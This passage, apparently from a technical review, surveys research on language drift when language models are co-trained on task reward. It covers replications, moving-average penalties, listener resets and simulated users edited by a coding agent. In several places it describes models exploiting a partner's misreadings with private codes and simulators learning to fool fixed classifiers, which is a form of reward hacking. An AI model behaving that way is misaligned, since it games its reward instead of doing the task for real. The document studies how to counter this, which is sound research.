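The link to human language comes only from the original training. After that, the method relies on imitation to filter out odd usages, because a student with little time to learn should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's messages before the exceptions. In most rounds, a general language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

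This filter should work better on garbled sentences than on a consistent swap, because a regular pattern, such as always writing "square" for the circle, is easy to copy. The translation results are compatible with this. The English became 11% more probable under the language model, but a picture-matching model found the right photograph from it no more often than before.

In a small game with 3,125 objects, the students did best when the teachers practised for a moderate time. With too little practice, imitation kept interrupting task learning, and with too much, the students copied teachers that had already drifted.

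In the translation game, Seeded Iterated Learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Ordinary co-training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Lu and colleagues also stopped Seeded Iterated Learning after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary co-training. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising. In this experiment, Seeded Iterated Learning protected the English only while it continued, and the incentive to drift remained after 60,000 steps.

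### A replication and a penalty

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the translation game in *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022) and got quite different results. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over five runs.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 32.6 | 18.0 |
| Speaker fixed, listener learns | 32.6 | 25.1 |
| Co-training on reward alone | 30.0 | 30.3 |
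| Fluency score added | 31.5 | 30.2 |
| Human examples mixed in | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Penalty towards a moving average | 32.6 | 29.8 |

Co-training on reward alone lowered the English score by only 2.6 points in the replication, compared with almost 15 in the original study. The replication used a different way of estimating how much better than usual each message had done, among other small changes, but Noukhovitch and colleagues think the stopping point is a likelier explanation. Earlier studies kept training after the German score had levelled off, and those extra updates could only add drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose learning rates so that each method peaked near the end of its run. If they are right, a developer can avoid part of the drift by stopping when the task score stops improving.

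In a replication attempt, Seeded Iterated Learning did worse than no protection against drift. The researchers worked with the method's inventors for many months but could not get a student to outperform the teacher it had imitated, a step the method depends on. The inventors' own result was favourable, and neither team has identified why the two results differ.

The best compromise came from a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but the reference here was a moving average of the speaker's own parameters instead of the fixed pretrained model. After each update, with $\theta$ for the speaker's parameters and $\bar\theta$ for the average,

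$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly below 1.

This reference follows the speaker, so it limits how fast the language changes but not how far. If the speaker moves a steady distance $v$ with each update, the average trails it by $v/(1-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.99$, that is the distance the speaker covers in 100 updates, however long training has lasted. Over 40,000 updates, a speaker with a persistent incentive to drift could move far from its starting point while staying close to its reference.

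In the replication, the English did not drift at all under this penalty. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that drift in this game comes mainly from noisy updates, and a moving average smooths those out well. It would presumably work less well against a lasting incentive, such as a nonsense word that a particular listener always misreads in the speaker's favour.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 follow-up by Noukhovitch and colleagues, restores a link to the pretrained model. It periodically replaces the speaker with its moving average, then sets the average back to the pretrained model. Because the average restarts from parameters trained on human data, the next reset pulls the speaker part of the way back. They report higher reward with less drift than other methods on the translation game, without adding a penalty to the reward.

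The 2022 replication also measured drift in the listener by scoring its German translations of English captions written by people. Under almost every method, the listener understood human English about as well as before or better, even after learning to read its speaker's drifted English. This is useful to a developer who plans to deploy the listener, for example as a booking system that reads customers' requests. But an updated listener can pass a test on human text and still reward a private code, because it may understand both.

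### Starting again with a new listener

A developer could also replace the listener, so that the speaker never grows used to one partner's habits. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, tested this after splitting the speaker's loss into two parts. In their game, the speaker describes an object $X$ with a message $M$, and the listener has to reconstruct the object. The loss is

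$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + E_m\left[D_{KL}\left(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\right)\right].$$

The term $H(X \mid M)$ measures how ambiguous the messages are, and it is zero if each message refers to a single object. The other term measures the gap between the actual listener $\rho$ and an ideal listener $\rho^*$ that knows exactly how the speaker uses every message. Rita and colleagues call it the co-adaptation loss because the listener can reduce it by learning the speaker's usage, and the speaker can reduce it by choosing messages the listener already understands.

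In the two-word game, suppose the speaker always uses the English word and the listener gives the right object a probability of 0.9. The messages are unambiguous, so the whole loss, about 0.105, is co-adaptation loss. If the speaker instead always uses the swapped code, and the listener has learned it well enough to give the right object the same probability, the loss is the same, so neither part of the loss is lower for English.

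The split shows where training goes wrong on new objects. Rita and colleagues created a million objects, each with six attributes, and trained a pair on 4,000 of them. The ambiguity term fell to zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss fell for familiar objects but rose for new ones. The speaker's messages about new objects were unambiguous, but its listener could not interpret them.

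The researchers then reset the listener to random parameters after every update of the speaker and retrained it on the speaker's current messages. With fewer than 50 training steps, the listener did not learn the code. Between 50 and 250 steps, the pair did almost perfectly on familiar and new objects. Beyond 250 steps, the listener memorised the training objects and the score on new ones collapsed. When they stopped the listener's training at the point where it scored best on a separate set of objects, the average score on new objects was 0.95, compared with 0.58 when the listener learned continuously. They computed both scores with another freshly trained listener to judge the speaker's code fairly.

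The result held in games with photographs. When training used 1% of a collection of celebrity portraits, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.69. Resetting the listener after every update takes a lot of computation, but standard ways of keeping a listener from memorising its training data recovered much of the gain, up to 0.87 in the game with invented objects.

All the codes in this study were invented, so it did not directly test drift from English. A new listener that learns only from the speaker's messages will learn whatever code the speaker uses. Resetting the listener therefore removes codes that depend on one listener's history, which helps with new objects, but no number of resets would remove a code in which "square" means the circle. To make the new listener move the speaker towards English, a developer would have to train it on human descriptions and freeze it. The speaker would then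 have less time to find and exploit any one listener's mistakes, though new listeners trained on the same data may make some of the same mistakes.

### Refitting a simulated user to people

Recent work on simulated users also trains one side at a time, but the simulator learns to resemble people instead of learning from shared success. Phan and colleagues finish training the simulator before the agent starts to learn. In *TRACER*, the simulator talks to a fixed assistant until the simulated customer buys, leaves or reaches a turn limit, and the simulator's reward depends on how closely the conversation follows a real customer's.

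*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* rewards the simulator for conversations that look real to a small classifier, which is trained to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Since a simulator can learn to fool a classifier that never changes, the researchers retrain the classifier every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of its training data comes from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, which should stop the simulator from returning to behavior that fooled an earlier version. A small penalty also discourages the simulator from moving away from its earlier training.

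These checks compare the simulator with records of people talking to some other assistant. If the agent later starts asking customers to confirm four things in one message, the records may contain no human reply to a message like that. The remedy is to gather new conversations between people and the improved agent. In the full cycle, a developer would:

1. freeze the simulator and train the agent with it;
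2. let people talk to the agent;
3. retrain the simulator on what these people wrote;
4. test it on conversations kept out of the retraining;
5. freeze it and train the agent again.

The human replies would tie each new simulator to people. Retraining the simulator on the agent's successful conversations with the old simulator would remove this link, and the result would be much the same as training the agent and simulator in turns.

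The number of human conversations needed depends on how rare the situation is. Suppose a simulated customer approves a fee in 95% of those four-part messages and real customers do so in 70%. If 200 human conversations all contain such a message, the standard error of the human rate is about 3 points, so the 25-point gap is obvious. If only one conversation in 50 contains one, the developer has about four examples, too few to correct the simulator reliably. Lowe and colleagues' four-word test suggests that retraining would then fix the mistakes the new conversations cover and leave the others in place.

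### Editing the simulated user's rules

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, update the training setup while an interactive agent learns. At fixed intervals, the coding agent reads the conversations, rewards and training statistics, looks for problems, and changes the simulated user, the reward or the training settings without stopping the run. It can also restart training and reuse what it learned from earlier runs, up to a limit of five.

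Part of the simulated user is a program whose explicit rules decide, based on the agent's message, what the user reveals. The coding agent can change these rules, for example how many facts each reply contains and how often the user volunteers one. CoSER, a language model trained for role play, supplies the rest of the user's replies. In ColBench's programming tasks, where the agent has to write a function from an incomplete description, the program and CoSER shared the role of user equally.

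Cai and colleagues tested the trained agents with a different simulated user, GPT-4o-mini. The overall score in the table combines ColBench with seven environments from UserGym, a collection of tasks that involve questioning, persuading or helping a user.

| Measure | Fixed setup | InfoPO, a strong earlier method | EAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, Qwen3-4B | 0.462 | 0.545 | 0.627 |
| Overall score, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.615 |
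| ColBench success, Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| ColBench success, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.0% | 42.6% | 53.3% |
| tau²-bench average, Qwen3-4B | 18.5 | 18.0 | 21.5 |

The gains on ColBench are large, but the comparison is uneven. EAU could use several training runs and the coding agent's own computation, and most of the earlier methods' scores come from another paper. On tau²-bench, the gain was 3 points, and InfoPO did better on the retail tasks. The paper reports a 14.7% improvement over InfoPO for Qwen2.5-7B, but the scores in its main table give 13%.

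It is also doubtful that updating the user produced the gains. In a separate ColBench test with no coding agent, Qwen3-4B succeeded 20.0% of the time after training with the language model as the user, 17.7% with the rules alone and 21.3% with an even mixture, and these differences could be chance. Cai and colleagues also list what the coding agent changed in two ColBench runs:

- It raised the number of facts per reply from one to three. The user then gave away the reference solution, and the coding agent reversed the change.
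- It made the user volunteer information more often. Success rose, but the rate at which the agent asked questions fell from 40% to 26%, and the coding agent reversed this change too.
- It tried several thresholds for matching a question with a fact. None made a difference larger than the noise.
- Two other settings turned out not to control what their names suggested.

None of these edits to the user clearly helped. For some conversations, it mattered more to fix a counter outside the user's rules, which had missed certain questions and left 41% of the episodes deadlocked. Cai and colleagues did not test the user edits separately from the repairs, reward changes and reuse of earlier runs, so these other changes may explain most of the improvement.

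The change to how often the simulated user volunteers information made it drift towards being an easy customer. The coding agent would have kept the change if it had looked only at success. It noticed the drop in questions, but its judgement was the only safeguard because it had no record of how often people volunteer such information. Editing rules can therefore keep a simulated user consistent without making it behave more like a person.

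The setup addresses the problem of a user that never becomes harder. A change that increases difficulty takes effect only after the agent's recent success rate in training reaches 80%, and the program rejected four proposals to change the limit on turns because the agent had not yet reached that rate. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yu and others that co-trains the simulated user to stop the agent from overfitting to one fixed behaviour.

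Cai and colleagues did not measure language drift, and no people talked to their agents. The reward never updates the role-playing model, so that half of the simulated user cannot learn a private code with the agent, but the agent can still learn whatever phrasing triggers the rules. The term "template collapse" appears in the coding agent's log and presumably means that the agent's messages had become formulaic, but Cai and colleagues give no figures for how its wording changed. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people, but they kept each simulator frozen throughout training, so their results cannot show whether an update would have brought drift back.
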